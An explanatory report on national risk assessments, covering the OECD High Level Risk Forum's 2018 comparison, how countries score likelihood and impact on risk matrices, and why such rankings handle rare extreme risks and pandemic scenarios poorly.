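# How the OECD High Level Risk Forum Compares National Risk Assessments

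## What is the OECD High Level Risk Forum, and what did it compare?

A national risk assessment is a government's attempt to judge, on common scales, the disasters, accidents and attacks that could hit the whole country. A typical one covers floods, pandemics, cyber-attacks, power cuts and terrorism. Analysts in a ministry or civil protection agency describe each danger, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and compare the results so that ministers can decide what to prepare for first. Some governments also publish a version called a national risk register, which is often less detailed than the internal one.

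The rise of national risk assessments in Europe dates to the early 2000s, according to Lidén (2021) in *National Risk Assessments*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Lidén names Britain and the Netherlands, which introduced public assessments in 2007 and 2008, as the pioneers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, has compared these assessments through its High Level Risk Forum (the Forum). Its fullest comparison, published in 2018, covers twenty countries.

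### Why governments want one list

The case for a single list of risks is mostly that it helps a government divide money and attention. A water agency can rank rivers and a police force can rank terrorist groups, but neither can say whether the next euro should go to dykes, vaccines or backup servers. Attention is harder to ration than money because people tend to stay focused on the last shock. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which replaced rogue states and great-power rivalry as the world's main security concern within a day in September 2001. Counterterrorism still dominated many national security agendas in February 2022, when large-scale war was about to return to Europe.

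Common scales partly protect officials from that pull. Lidén points out that the British, Dutch, Norwegian, Swedish and Danish assessments all identified a pandemic as the most serious type of risk when public attention was on terrorism. These rankings do not show whether the governments then prepared for one.

A ranking of risks also differs from a ranking of threats. A country may face a significant danger of earthquakes and still rate the risk as low if its buildings are strong and its rescue services capable. In principle, a ranking of risks therefore shows where extra resources would do the most good. But analysts need an overview of the whole country's institutions, infrastructure and social systems to produce one, so the work is well beyond most citizens.

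Lidén recounts a 2012 study of the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments by Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, who argued that governments present the results as objective and gloss over the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty behind them. In their view, experts end up deciding what the population needs protection from, with little public involvement. This is more an objection to how governments present their lists than to having one. It still matters for comparing countries, because if political choices go into a list, two governments can rank the same hazard differently without either having made a mistake.

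### What governments agreed to in 2014

The shared vocabulary comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (the Recommendation), which ministers adopted in Paris on 6 May 2014. It defines critical risks as "threats and hazards that pose the most strategically significant risk" because of their probability or likelihood and the national significance of the disruption they would cause. The examples range from sudden events such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks to gradual ones such as pandemics. They also include "steady-state" risks, notably illicit trade and organised crime. These fit the definition a little awkwardly because organised crime is ongoing, so an assessor has to ask about its scale rather than its likelihood.

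The same text defines a national risk assessment as any "product or process" that gathers information about risks to the country as a whole and gives each of them a "value". Its purpose is to inform priorities and decisions and to help officials develop or compare courses of action. The definition is loose enough to cover both a classified spreadsheet and a published book of scenarios. The Council set no list of hazards, time horizon or scale for the "value", so every country could comply and the results could still be impossible to compare.

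Most of what the Council asked of countries on risk assessment is in Principle III. Countries should assess natural, technological and human-caused risks together (an all-hazards approach) and use the results to set priorities for disaster reduction, emergency capabilities and financial protection. They should revise the assessment periodically to reflect recent events, shifting priorities and new information. After a disaster, they should investigate the damage and losses as soon as possible. The results of horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new or changing risks), risk assessment and early warning should "feed directly into timely decision making".

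The wording on links between risks is softer. Countries should "consider identifying" how one type of critical risk connects to another, and how hazardous events might follow each other or cascade.

The Council also asked countries to map illicit activities so that officials can compare crime and terrorism with natural hazards at national level. It asked them to understand risks in terms of "likelihood, plausibility and impacts", but did not define plausibility. The term presumably helps with events that have no track record from which to calculate a probability, but each government has to decide for itself what counts as plausible.

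### Who sits in the Forum and what it can do

The Forum dates from 2011 and belongs to the OECD's Public Governance Committee. According to the OECD's latest progress report, the Forum developed the Recommendation under the committee's purview. In evidence to a British government review, the OECD described the Forum as a platform where policymakers and senior executives from the public and private sectors could improve preparation for large-scale shocks.

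Most participants in the Forum are professional risk managers. PreventionWeb's notice for the *7th OECD High Level Risk Forum* mentions managers from government and business, along with selected experts from universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. The agenda for the OECD's 2023 webinar *Emerging Critical Risks* names Caitlin Durkovich, a deputy homeland security adviser on the US National Security Council, as the Forum's chair. Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance broking and risk advice, calls itself a strategic partner of the Forum in *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* and reports that it took part throughout a 2016 survey of 34 countries.

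The Forum's meetings address current concerns. Delegates at the tenth meeting discussed how OECD countries were adapting to COVID-19. At the thirteenth, according to the OECD, they shared their experience of how artificial intelligence is being used to intensify security risks to critical infrastructure.

The Forum mainly gives its members information through cross-country analysis, thematic research and peer reviews, in which the OECD examines one country's risk management in depth. Japan, Italy, France and Mexico had early peer reviews. The Forum cannot order a government to assess its risks. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding either, as the OECD (2026) explained when it put a draft revision of this one out for public comment, but they carry a political commitment and an expectation that Adherents, the countries that have signed up, will do their best to follow them. The OECD's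 *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* counts 41 Adherents, including three from outside the organisation (Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia). After 2014, the Forum's role was to promote the Recommendation, support the monitoring of its implementation and help report on it within three years.

### From global shocks to national lists

The OECD studied large risks before the Forum existed. Its 2003 book, *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, covered natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. *Future Global Shocks*, published in August 2011 in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, examined events that begin locally and spread around the world through the connections of the modern economy. The related case studies covered financial crises, pandemics, cyber risks, social unrest and geomagnetic storms (disturbances of the earth's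 magnetic field that can damage power grids). According to the OECD summary, the remedies were to diversify or duplicate complex systems where that was affordable, and to make society more resilient where it was not.

The move toward comparing national lists came through finance. In November 2012 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies launched a framework for disaster risk assessment and risk financing at a meeting of finance ministers in Mexico City. Lidén, citing the 2018 report, writes that this link to financial risk management led European governments and the European Union to invest in national risk assessment. It cannot be the only reason, because the British and Dutch assessments were several years old by then and the EU had issued guidelines in 2010. But the link to finance helps explain why Principle III also has a passage on contingent liabilities, the costs a treasury would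 have to pay after a disaster.

In 2013, Stéphane Jacobzone, a counsellor in the OECD's public governance directorate, used the G20 framework to describe how thirteen countries were approaching national risk assessment. *Country Risk Assessment and Management* records whether each country had an assessment, which hazards it covered, whether the whole of government took part and what the assessment was for. Nine countries had a national assessment, Australia had assessments at state level, and France, Sweden and Turkey were still preparing theirs. Mexico's assessment covered natural hazards and industrial accidents, while most of the others also covered deliberate attacks or other human-caused dangers. Jacobzone thought the assessments were useful for strategic thinking and coordination, but warned readers against false precision.

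That table shows that most of Jacobzone's thirteen countries already had a national risk assessment before the Recommendation existed. This complicates the OECD's later claim, in the conclusions of its progress report, that the Recommendation influenced many Adherents to use such assessments. EU members also had another reason to produce them because, by Lidén's account, the EU began in 2013 to require a summary of national risk assessments every three years, starting in 2015. Unlike the OECD, the EU can bind its members. The Recommendation may well have helped to spread common terms and encouraged latecomers, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other influences.

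### The 2018 report

The OECD's *National Risk Assessments: A Cross Country Perspective*, a 304-page report published on 5 March 2018, describes practice in only twenty countries, all OECD members. The OECD set out to identify good governance practices in establishing an assessment, show how governments use the results in public policy, describe the remaining difficulties and recommend improvements. The report has chapters on single countries as well as comparative material, including a part on categories of impact, the kinds of harm that assessors count.

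The country chapters cover much the same topics as the G20 framework and Jacobzone's overview: who governs the process, how open it is, how analysts identify hazards and how the government communicates the results. In the chapter on Canada, the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* treats legislation as a core element of the system. The law gives one ministry the lead and makes other ministries responsible for their own sectors, which helps them apply a single standardised method. The Canadian government publishes this method but withholds the full resulting risk profile, citing national security.

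According to the OECD's *National Risk Assessments*, the Danish Emergency Management Agency publishes its National Risk Profile so that public bodies and companies can plan their own response, and communicating the results is central to its strategy. Outsiders can therefore examine Denmark's conclusions, whereas in Canada only the method is fully open to inspection. The agency built the 2013 profile on events that had affected Denmark before and that it therefore considered likely to happen again. This bases the estimates on real events, but makes it harder to include hazards with no Danish precedent.

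Lidén's main takeaway from the report is how varied the assessments are. They have different names, such as national risk registers and national threat assessments. Some governments assess selected scenarios, each describing one specific way a hazard could strike, while others try to cover every actual risk to the state and its citizens. Readers of the Norwegian chapter may need to check which version they have, because a correction sheet, the OECD's *National Risk Assessment* (2017), announces extensive changes to the text on all ten of its pages.

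### Different purposes, different lists

Some of the variety comes from the fact that governments want these assessments for different things. Jacobzone set out the purposes of five of them as they stood in 2013:

| Country | What the assessment is for | Who coordinates it | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Emergency planning by the departments that "own" each risk | Public Safety Canada, under legislation | Internal |
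| Netherlands | Finding general capabilities to invest in, and setting planning assumptions | Minister of Security and Justice | Published |
| Norway | An overall picture for senior decision makers and politicians; also informs local officials | Ministry of Justice, mostly informally | Published |
| United Kingdom | Contingency planning and guidance for regional and local authorities | Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office | Published |
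| United States | Deciding where the country needs core capabilities, and setting targets for them | Department of Homeland Security | Internal |

A severe flood and a chemical accident might both force a large evacuation. For the Dutch purpose the two overlap a good deal, since the same buses, shelters and warning systems serve both, and an analyst might reasonably keep only the more demanding one. A Canadian analyst could not drop either so easily, because the department responsible for the dropped hazard would lose its basis for planning. Norwegian politicians who want an overall picture may be better served by a few scenarios worked out in detail. A hazard's absence from a country's list is therefore weak evidence that the government thinks it unimportant.

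The purpose of a country's risk assessment can also change over time. In the Netherlands, ANV's *National Risk Assessment* (2023) is offered as input to the National Security Strategy, resilience assessments and crisis management. The same analysts' network produced annual assessments up to 2014, a National Risk Profile in 2016 and another assessment in 2019. A change between two Dutch lists may therefore reflect a new purpose as well as a change in the risks.

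Even neighbours with similar institutions do not list the same kind of item in their assessments. PRIO's *Nordic Noir*, a comparison of Nordic assessments, contrasts the detailed single scenarios in Norwegian and Swedish reports with Finland's 24 "threat scenarios and disruptions". Each Finnish entry describes several potential threats and is closer to the "incident types" that Denmark uses. If one country scores a particular pandemic and another scores pandemics in general, the two scores measure different things.

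*National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Center for Security Studies (CSS) in Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re rated five hazards that cross borders: electricity shortage, nuclear accident, pandemic, severe space weather and volcanic eruption. The ratings differed notably in both likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these hazards is correlated. Differences in impact can be real, since one country may depend more on its power grid or have fewer hospital beds. Geography is less likely to explain the differences in likelihood, because a single solar storm could reach all nine countries at once. Some of the gap probably comes from the assessors, who may have had storms of different severity in mind. Before comparing two countries' ratings, a reader has to find out how severe a storm each country assumed.

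## How do governments turn a list of hazards into a ranking?

The closest thing to a standard procedure comes from the European Commission's *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010), which predate the OECD's 2018 comparison. Analysts identify the risks, estimate each one's likelihood and consequences, and then compare the results with criteria for what the country is prepared to tolerate. The Commission wanted national assessments to become more comparable, but it prescribed no particular method of analysis and no criteria for tolerable risk. Governments have filled these gaps in different ways.

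### Who does the scoring

The Commission wants one authority to coordinate the work, and everyone involved to agree on the scoring criteria at the start and record why they included or left out each risk. Setting the scales first is sensible because a ministry that had already seen the scores could argue for class boundaries that favoured its own hazards.

In Britain the department responsible for a risk also scores it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Departments tend to have the best data on their own risks, but they also have budgets to defend. As a check, a network of experts from industry, charities, universities and government questions the evidence and helps resolve inconsistent scores (UK Government, *National Risk Register*, 2025).

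Other countries give the job to different people. The *Futureproof IE report* (2024), from an Irish project that reviewed the methods of thirteen other countries, describes the Dutch analysts' network as seven permanent member organisations and a wider group of consultancies and research agencies. In Finland, experts from each branch of government write up the threats in their own field, and a working group led by the interior ministry edits the results. Italy relies on computer simulations without consulting experts, which is feasible partly because its list contains only natural hazards, such as earthquakes, volcanic activity and droughts.

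### Getting onto the list

For Ireland's 2023 assessment, departments and agencies nominated risks, and officials added others from regional emergency registers and a separate government overview of strategic risks. A working group removed duplicates, and a government subgroup then removed any risk that a department or region could manage alone. This left 22 risks for the experts to score.

The working group also removed risks that it judged to have a low probability and a high impact. *Futureproof IE report* presents the deeper review as a way to comply with EU guidance on focusing on key risks, but the European Commission's 2010 text supports keeping the largest of these risks. Under that text, governments should consider at least the significant hazards that have an annual probability of 1% or more and could affect more than about 50 people or cost more than about €100 million. They should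 also consider less likely hazards, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, if the likely impact is above 0.6% of gross national income.

Britain has set a much lower threshold. An internal guide to an older edition of the assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, generally requires at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. An attack can qualify instead on credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. A steering group then checks whether the scenario has consequences that no other risk on the list covers. A hazard can therefore be rejected because a more likely one would require much the same response. Rejected risks go "under review" and may come back.

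The Commission thought 50 to 100 scenarios feasible for a first round of identification, but suggested that beginners analyse only the 10 to 20 most important. In 2019, the American emergency agency FEMA started with 59 threats and hazards and ended with nine scenarios covering six of them. It chose the scenarios that would most challenge the country's capabilities.

### Choosing the scenario

A hazard such as flooding has a range of likelihoods and impacts, because small floods are common and large ones are rare. Analysts therefore have to choose a flood of a particular size before they can score the risk. The Commission quotes a warning from ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, that the probability must be that of the chosen consequences and not of the event as a whole. Pairing the chance of any flood with the damage from the worst one would greatly exaggerate the risk.

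The UK and Ireland both use a reasonable worst case, a scenario severe enough to test the country's plans but plausible. The UK's 2025 register defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once analysts have discounted "highly unlikely variations". This is meant to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to an internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published.

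The definition gives no probability for "highly unlikely". The British threshold of 1 in 100,000 rules out the most remote scenarios, but two teams could meet it and still choose floods whose probabilities differ by a factor of 100. The Commission called the remaining uncertainties in this approach "immense". Much therefore depends on whether a government publishes the details of its scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) at least states the main assumption for a pandemic, that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and gives that scenario a 5–25% chance within five years.

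A government can instead score the most likely case, which is more useful to a local official planning for an ordinary bad winter than to someone deciding how large a national stockpile should be. Croatia's working groups write one scenario for the most likely adverse event and another for the worst possible consequences, and plot them on separate matrices. Poland considers a range of scenarios rather than a single reasonable worst case. The Commission recommends at least three intensities for any hazard likely to cause serious damage more than once in ten years.

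Britain adds scenarios when they would have substantially different impacts or need different planning. Its 2025 register has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water floods, and for national and regional power failures. The three flood entries differ mostly in the kind of flood, while Croatia's pairs of scenarios differ in severity. The 2026 edition of Britain's register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

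### Likelihood depends on how long you wait

A "1-in-100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of at least one such flood in five years is one minus the chance of none. If the years are independent, that is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. For the same river, the chance is about 2% over two years and about 22% over 25 years.

Governments use different horizons and cut the resulting scale in different places. These are the classes in the British register of 2025 and, as *Futureproof IE report* records them, in the Dutch assessment of 2022, the Irish one of 2023 and the Slovenian one of 2018:

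| Class | United Kingdom: chance in 5 years (2 for attacks) | Netherlands: chance in 5 years | Ireland: average interval | Slovenia: chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.05% | 100 years or more | Up to 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.05–0.5% | 51–100 years | 0.4–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–5% | 11–50 years | 1–4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 5–50% | 1–10 years | 4–20% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 50% | Under a year, or ongoing | Above 20% |

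An accident that happens on average once in 15 years has about a 29% chance of happening within five years, which is enough for the top score of 5 in Britain. The same accident would score 4 in the Netherlands and Slovenia, and 3 in Ireland, where that score is officially labelled "Unlikely".

The scales also differ at the rare end. An event expected once in 100 years has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years, so Ireland would give a 1 to almost everything that Britain spreads over classes 1, 2 and 3. This made little practical difference in 2023, when the Irish experts put none of the 22 risks in the lowest class, presumably because the screening had already removed most of the candidates for it.

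Class boundaries can matter as much as horizons. The 1-in-100-year flood falls just below class 4 in both Britain and the Netherlands. If hydrologists revised it to a 1-in-95-year flood, its five-year chance would rise to about 5.1% and its score would go up by one.

Britain has changed the period over which it assesses the likelihood of risks more than once. The 2017 register used five years, the 2020 edition used one, and since 2023 the period has been five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for attacks. Anyone comparing the likelihood of a British risk over time has to adjust for these changes.

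### Attacks without a track record

Analysts can estimate the frequency of floods and train crashes from past records, but they have no such records for a new kind of terrorist attack, and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The Commission left terrorism and other malicious threats out of its 2010 guidelines.

Up to 2017, Britain plotted attacks on a separate matrix that measured plausibility instead of likelihood, and the two scales were not directly comparable. Since 2020, it has plotted all risks on one matrix. For attacks, assessors judge the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They combine these judgements into a percentage using a "yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to attach numbers to phrases such as "highly unlikely".

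The yardstick is imprecise at the low probabilities where national risks tend to fall. "Remote chance" covers 0 to 5%, a range that includes the three lowest classes on the matrix. To distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 3, an analyst needs a more precise probability than the phrase gives.

The UK Government describes the likelihoods of attacks and accidents as comparable, but it assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five, which complicates the comparison. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. Over two years the attack comes to 4.0% and scores 3, while over five years the accident comes to 9.6% and scores 4. The horizon for attacks is shorter because malicious threats change much faster than natural ones. Still, a reader who sees the two dots in different columns could easily conclude that the accident is more likely.

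The Dutch scale ties percentages to evidence. A scenario is "somewhat likely" if it is conceivable but there are no specific indications that it will happen, and "very likely" only if there are such indications. This gives analysts something to look for when they have no frequency data. It also means that an attack planned in secret could stay in a low likelihood class until somebody detects it.

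### Adding up different kinds of harm

Impact is harder to score than likelihood because deaths, money and public anger have no common unit. The Commission measures human harm by number of people, economic and environmental harm in euros, and political and social harm in five descriptive classes. Britain scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international effects.

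Within each dimension, the government has to decide what counts as catastrophic. A disaster with 300 deaths scores 4 in Britain, where the top class begins above 1,000. It scores 5 in Ireland, where the top class begins at 1 death per 20,000 people, or about 255 in a population of 5.1 million. Ireland also sets its economic classes relative to size, and the highest starts at 8% of the annual government budget, or €7.3 billion in 2023. Its earlier criteria used fixed sums and casualty numbers, which McMullan, Brown and colleagues listed as a shortcoming in *Methodology, Process & Outcomes*, a presentation on the 2017 assessment.

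Relative thresholds suit a small country that wants to know what would overwhelm it. They are less suited to comparing countries, because the same accident counts as more serious in a smaller population. Britain's threshold of 1,000 deaths is roughly 1 in 69,000 inhabitants, so Britain is the stricter of the two by the relative measure.

Governments then have to combine the scores for the separate dimensions into one number. Slovenia averages three categories and rounds the result, so a disaster that scores 5 for its effect on people and 2 for each of the others scores 3 overall. The UK Government's 2026 guide says the most severe consequences drive the overall score. Taken literally, that would give the same disaster a 5. Compared with using the highest score, averaging moves disasters that do moderate harm in every category up the ranking and those that do terrible harm in only one category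 down.

The Commission prefers to keep the categories separate, with a matrix for each, and to combine them only for particular purposes. It also warns against double counting. For example, an injured person can be counted both as a casualty and in the cost of healthcare.

### From scores to a matrix

A risk matrix has likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each scenario goes in the cell where its two scores meet. The British scales are logarithmic, which lets a pandemic and a rail accident fit legibly on the same page. Each likelihood class is about five times the one before. The bands for deaths also rise about fivefold (1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and above), but those for economic cost rise tenfold, from millions of pounds to tens of billions.

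When impact and probability are independent of each other, the Commission calculates risk by multiplying them. A storm that does €10 million of damage every year then presents the same risk as one that does €350 million once in 35 years. *Futureproof IE report* multiplies Ireland's class scores in a similar way. On the experts' scores, cyber-attack, pandemic, disruption to critical supply chains and infections resistant to antimicrobial drugs tie for first place, with 20 out of a possible 25. Multiplying class scores is also not the same as multiplying the probabilities and losses behind them.

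Officials may not need a finer ranking than the colour bands on a risk matrix. In the internal British guide, red risks are likely to need specific plans, while generic preparations may cover the rest. Some dots on a matrix also represent more than one scenario. For example, the UK's 2025 register groups its most sensitive risks, such as conventional attacks on infrastructure, and plots the average of their scores.

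Several governments don't use the matrix. Denmark's 2022 profile rates 14 types of incident by the challenges they pose and the harm they do, and frequency is only one factor. Finland stopped assessing likelihood in its 2023 edition and rates only the impact on seven vital functions of society. FEMA also used no likelihood scores in 2019. These choices make some sense where the aim is to build capabilities, but they produce no likelihoods to compare with those of Britain or Ireland.

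### How sure are the assessors?

A dot on a matrix looks equally certain whether it comes from a century of river records or an afternoon's discussion. In his 2013 overview, Jacobzone recorded how five countries dealt with this:

- Canadian experts rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and ellipses around the central point on the chart showed the result.
- Dutch experts gave a high and a low estimate as well as their main one. Dissenting opinions went on record if facts, research or serious argument supported them.
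- American analysts calculated low and high bounds for both frequency and consequences. To avoid false precision, they reported only those differences between risks that remained significant despite the uncertainty.
- British officials relied on collective discussion and debate among a diverse group of stakeholders.
- Norway had no systematic treatment yet, though the authorities were revising their method.

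The American rule was the most demanding of these because it limited what the government could conclude. Readers can learn from a confidence rating how good the evidence is, but not how many classes off the likelihood estimate might be. High and low estimates show this, provided the experts are not overconfident about their range.

Britain has since moved closer to the Dutch practice. Its 2025 register gives likelihood and impact a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events, and lines extending from each dot show the uncertainty. Ireland now gives assessments one to three stars. Three stars require expert knowledge or good current data, as well as consistent agreement among the assessors. Croatia rates the unreliability of each result from 1 to 4, and Denmark publishes its scores as intervals. More governments now tell readers that a score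 is uncertain, but in ways that are still hard to compare.

### One flood, from nomination to cell

The following example is invented, including every figure about the river, but it uses the British classes from 2025. A water agency nominates flooding in a city of 400,000 people. The risk passes the screening because the damage would exceed what the city could handle and no other scenario on the list covers the same consequences. The agency then describes three versions of the flood, assuming that the existing defences stay in place:

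| Invented scenario | Average interval | Chance in 5 years | Likelihood score | Deaths (score) | Casualties (score) | Cost (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying streets flood | 20 years | 22.6% | 4 | 2 (1) | 15 (1) | £60 million (2) |
| City centre floods | 200 years | 2.5% | 3 | 30 (2) | 300 (3) | £4 billion (4) |
| Main dyke collapses | 2,000 years | 0.25% | 2 | 1,500 (5) | 5,000 (5) | £30 billion (5) |

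The experts consider the first version too mild to test national plans and the third too unlikely. They choose the flooded city centre as the reasonable worst case, which sets the likelihood score at 3. For simplicity, suppose deaths, casualties and cost are the only kinds of harm. Their average score is 3 and their highest is 4, so the flood goes in the "moderate" row if the government uses the average and the "significant" row if it uses the highest.

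If the government uses the highest score, the dot goes in the cell for likelihood 3 and impact 4. The hydrologists say the true interval could be anywhere from 80 to 400 years, which gives a five-year chance of 6.1% down to 1.2%, so the line through the dot extends into the next likelihood class. If the experts had chosen the dyke collapse instead, the same river would have appeared at likelihood 2 and impact 5.

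## Why do these rankings handle rare, extreme and new risks poorly?

The invented flood example shows part of the problem. If officials multiply the class scores, as Ireland does, the flooded city centre outranks the dyke collapse by 12 to 10. If they multiply deaths by probability instead, the dyke collapse is five times worse, with 3.75 expected deaths in five years against 0.75. The flooded centre has the higher expected cost, at £100 million against £75 million. Readers of the matrix can't compare expected deaths or costs, because it shows only the classes.

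### Coarse classes

The best-known critique of the matrix is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox compared the ratings that risks get on a matrix with the product of their probability and consequence. He noted that organisations use matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, and that little research has checked whether matrices improve their decisions.

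A risk grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, if size is measured as probability times consequence. In a two-by-two grid, probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. Risks in the lower half on both scales rate low, those in the upper half on both rate high, and the rest rate medium. A risk with a probability of 0.375 and a consequence of 0.375 rates low, and its product is 0.141. A risk with a probability of 0.10 and a consequence of 0.65 rates medium, though its product is only 0.065.

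The same reversal occurs among all risks whose probability and consequence add up to 0.75, as they do for both risks in this pair. Every such risk rated low has a larger product of probability and consequence than every one rated medium, so tossing a coin would be a better way to choose between a low and a medium risk than using the grid. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these, where the more frequent ones are milder. National risks such as floods often follow that pattern. In this example, though, the grid wrongly rates the rarer, more severe risk higher, so coarse classes are not in themselves biased against extremes.

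The colours cause a more specific problem for rare catastrophes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the whole of the lowest likelihood class must be green if three conditions hold: every red risk is larger than every green one, a small increase in a risk can't move it straight from green to red, and cells holding risks of similar size share a colour. That class extends down to a probability of zero, so it always covers negligible risks, but it also covers rare catastrophes. Officials can colour a catastrophe's cell green and reassure ministers about it, or colour the cell red and accept that the colours no longer track expected harm.

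Britain's logarithmic scales limit how badly risks can be misranked. Each class covers roughly a fivefold range, so expected deaths within one cell can differ by a factor of about 25. An event with a 4.9% chance of killing 190 people scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for deaths. One with a 1.1% chance of killing 210 scores 3 and 4, although its expected deaths are only a quarter as high. But if one risk's two scores add up to at least two points more than another's, it almost always has the higher expected deaths. That is tolerable for a planning tool, but it holds only where classes have limits at both ends. The class for likelihoods below 0.2% has no lower limit, and the class for death tolls above 1,000 has no upper limit.

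### A top row without a ceiling

In an illustrative example, one event happens on average once in 100 years and kills just over 1,000 people, while another happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10 million. Both belong in the top row of the British matrix. Over five years, the first has a 4.9% chance of happening and scores 3 for likelihood, while the second has a 0.05% chance and scores 1. The second therefore looks less urgent, even though it causes an average of about 1,000 deaths a year, compared with about 10 for the first.

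Real entries bunch together in the same way. The 2020 matrix, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* (2023) reproduces, had two entries in its top row: pandemics and larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The government's pandemic scenario at the time assumed 820,000 deaths, about 800 times the threshold for that row. In the UK Government's 2026 guide, a loss of drinking water, a national power cut and a pandemic all score 5.

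Britain's method of combining different kinds of harm also used to lower the scores of extreme events. According to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the overall impact score was then an average across several dimensions, which the former government chief scientific adviser John Beddington told the committee was not meaningful. The most severe consequences now determine the score. This should put more of the extreme events in the top row, but the score does not distinguish between events within that row.

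Adding a row for more than 100,000 deaths would be easy, but filling it would be harder because analysts have to extrapolate from smaller disasters. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns that it is difficult to be confident about events worse than any on record. The extra row might make little difference to the emergency response, since beyond a certain death toll a government might use everything it had anyway. The row matters more for prevention, because the difference between a thousand deaths and ten million affects how much is worth spending in advance.

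### One scenario for every pandemic

Pandemic planning before COVID-19 is the best-documented test of the reasonable worst case. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that British assessments consistently contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a small outbreak of a new disease, which the health department had modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003.

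| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The 2017 public register put deaths from emerging diseases even lower, at up to 100. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the Lords committee, told the House of Lords in January 2023 that some 211,000 people had since died.

COVID-19 therefore matched neither scenario. The planners had ranked pandemics at the top, and they had not underestimated how bad one could be, since COVID-19 killed fewer people than the influenza scenario assumed. But they had no scenario for a large pandemic of a disease other than influenza. This mattered because neither existing scenario gave officials a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate people on a national scale. In 2019 the influenza scenario left out the effect of any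 countermeasures, while the scenario for emerging diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak.

The screening rules probably contributed. A scenario had to be representative of the consequences it stood for, and officials assumed that influenza would represent all pandemics, so a large coronavirus outbreak would have looked like a duplicate. Yet in 2016 the government simulated a large outbreak in Britain of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. According to the Lords committee, the lessons covered quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling. The exercise did not lead to a pandemic-scale coronavirus scenario in the 2019 assessment.

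Hallett calls the missing scenario a fundamental error by the health department and the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, and rejects the defence that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. The officials had a better argument about resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that the aim was to build capabilities and adapt them quickly, and that her staff lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger.

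That argument explains why the list was short. But adaptation works only if the capabilities suit the next disease, and a plan for coping with mass illness did not provide the means to prevent it. Two or three pandemic scenarios that called for different responses would probably have been worth the staff time. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for every risk, and three current and former government chief scientific advisers gave the Lords similar advice.

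Britain has since changed the content of its risk assessments more than the method. Its 2022 assessment had more generic pandemic scenarios, and the 2026 register includes planning for "disease X", an unknown pathogen. The UK Health Security Agency's first published assessment of health risks includes a novel coronavirus pandemic. In the register's main pandemic entry, the assumption is still that up to 50% of people fall ill, as in the old influenza scenario, though the UK Government now adds that the true figure could be higher or lower.

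### Short horizons and missing records

A rare risk gets a score only if it counts as plausible within the assessment period, which in 2019 was two years. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended short periods to the Lords committee because uncertainty about where a risk is heading grows with time. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee concluded that the process was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks.

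A risk's score can depend heavily on how many years the assessment covers. Suppose a technological hazard has an annual probability that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The chance of at least one event is 0.3% over two years, 3.1% over five and 72% over ten. Analysts using a short horizon could get every annual figure right and still give the hazard a low score, because most of the danger comes later. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the Lords that assessors should separately examine how fast a risk grows, which they called its "velocity".

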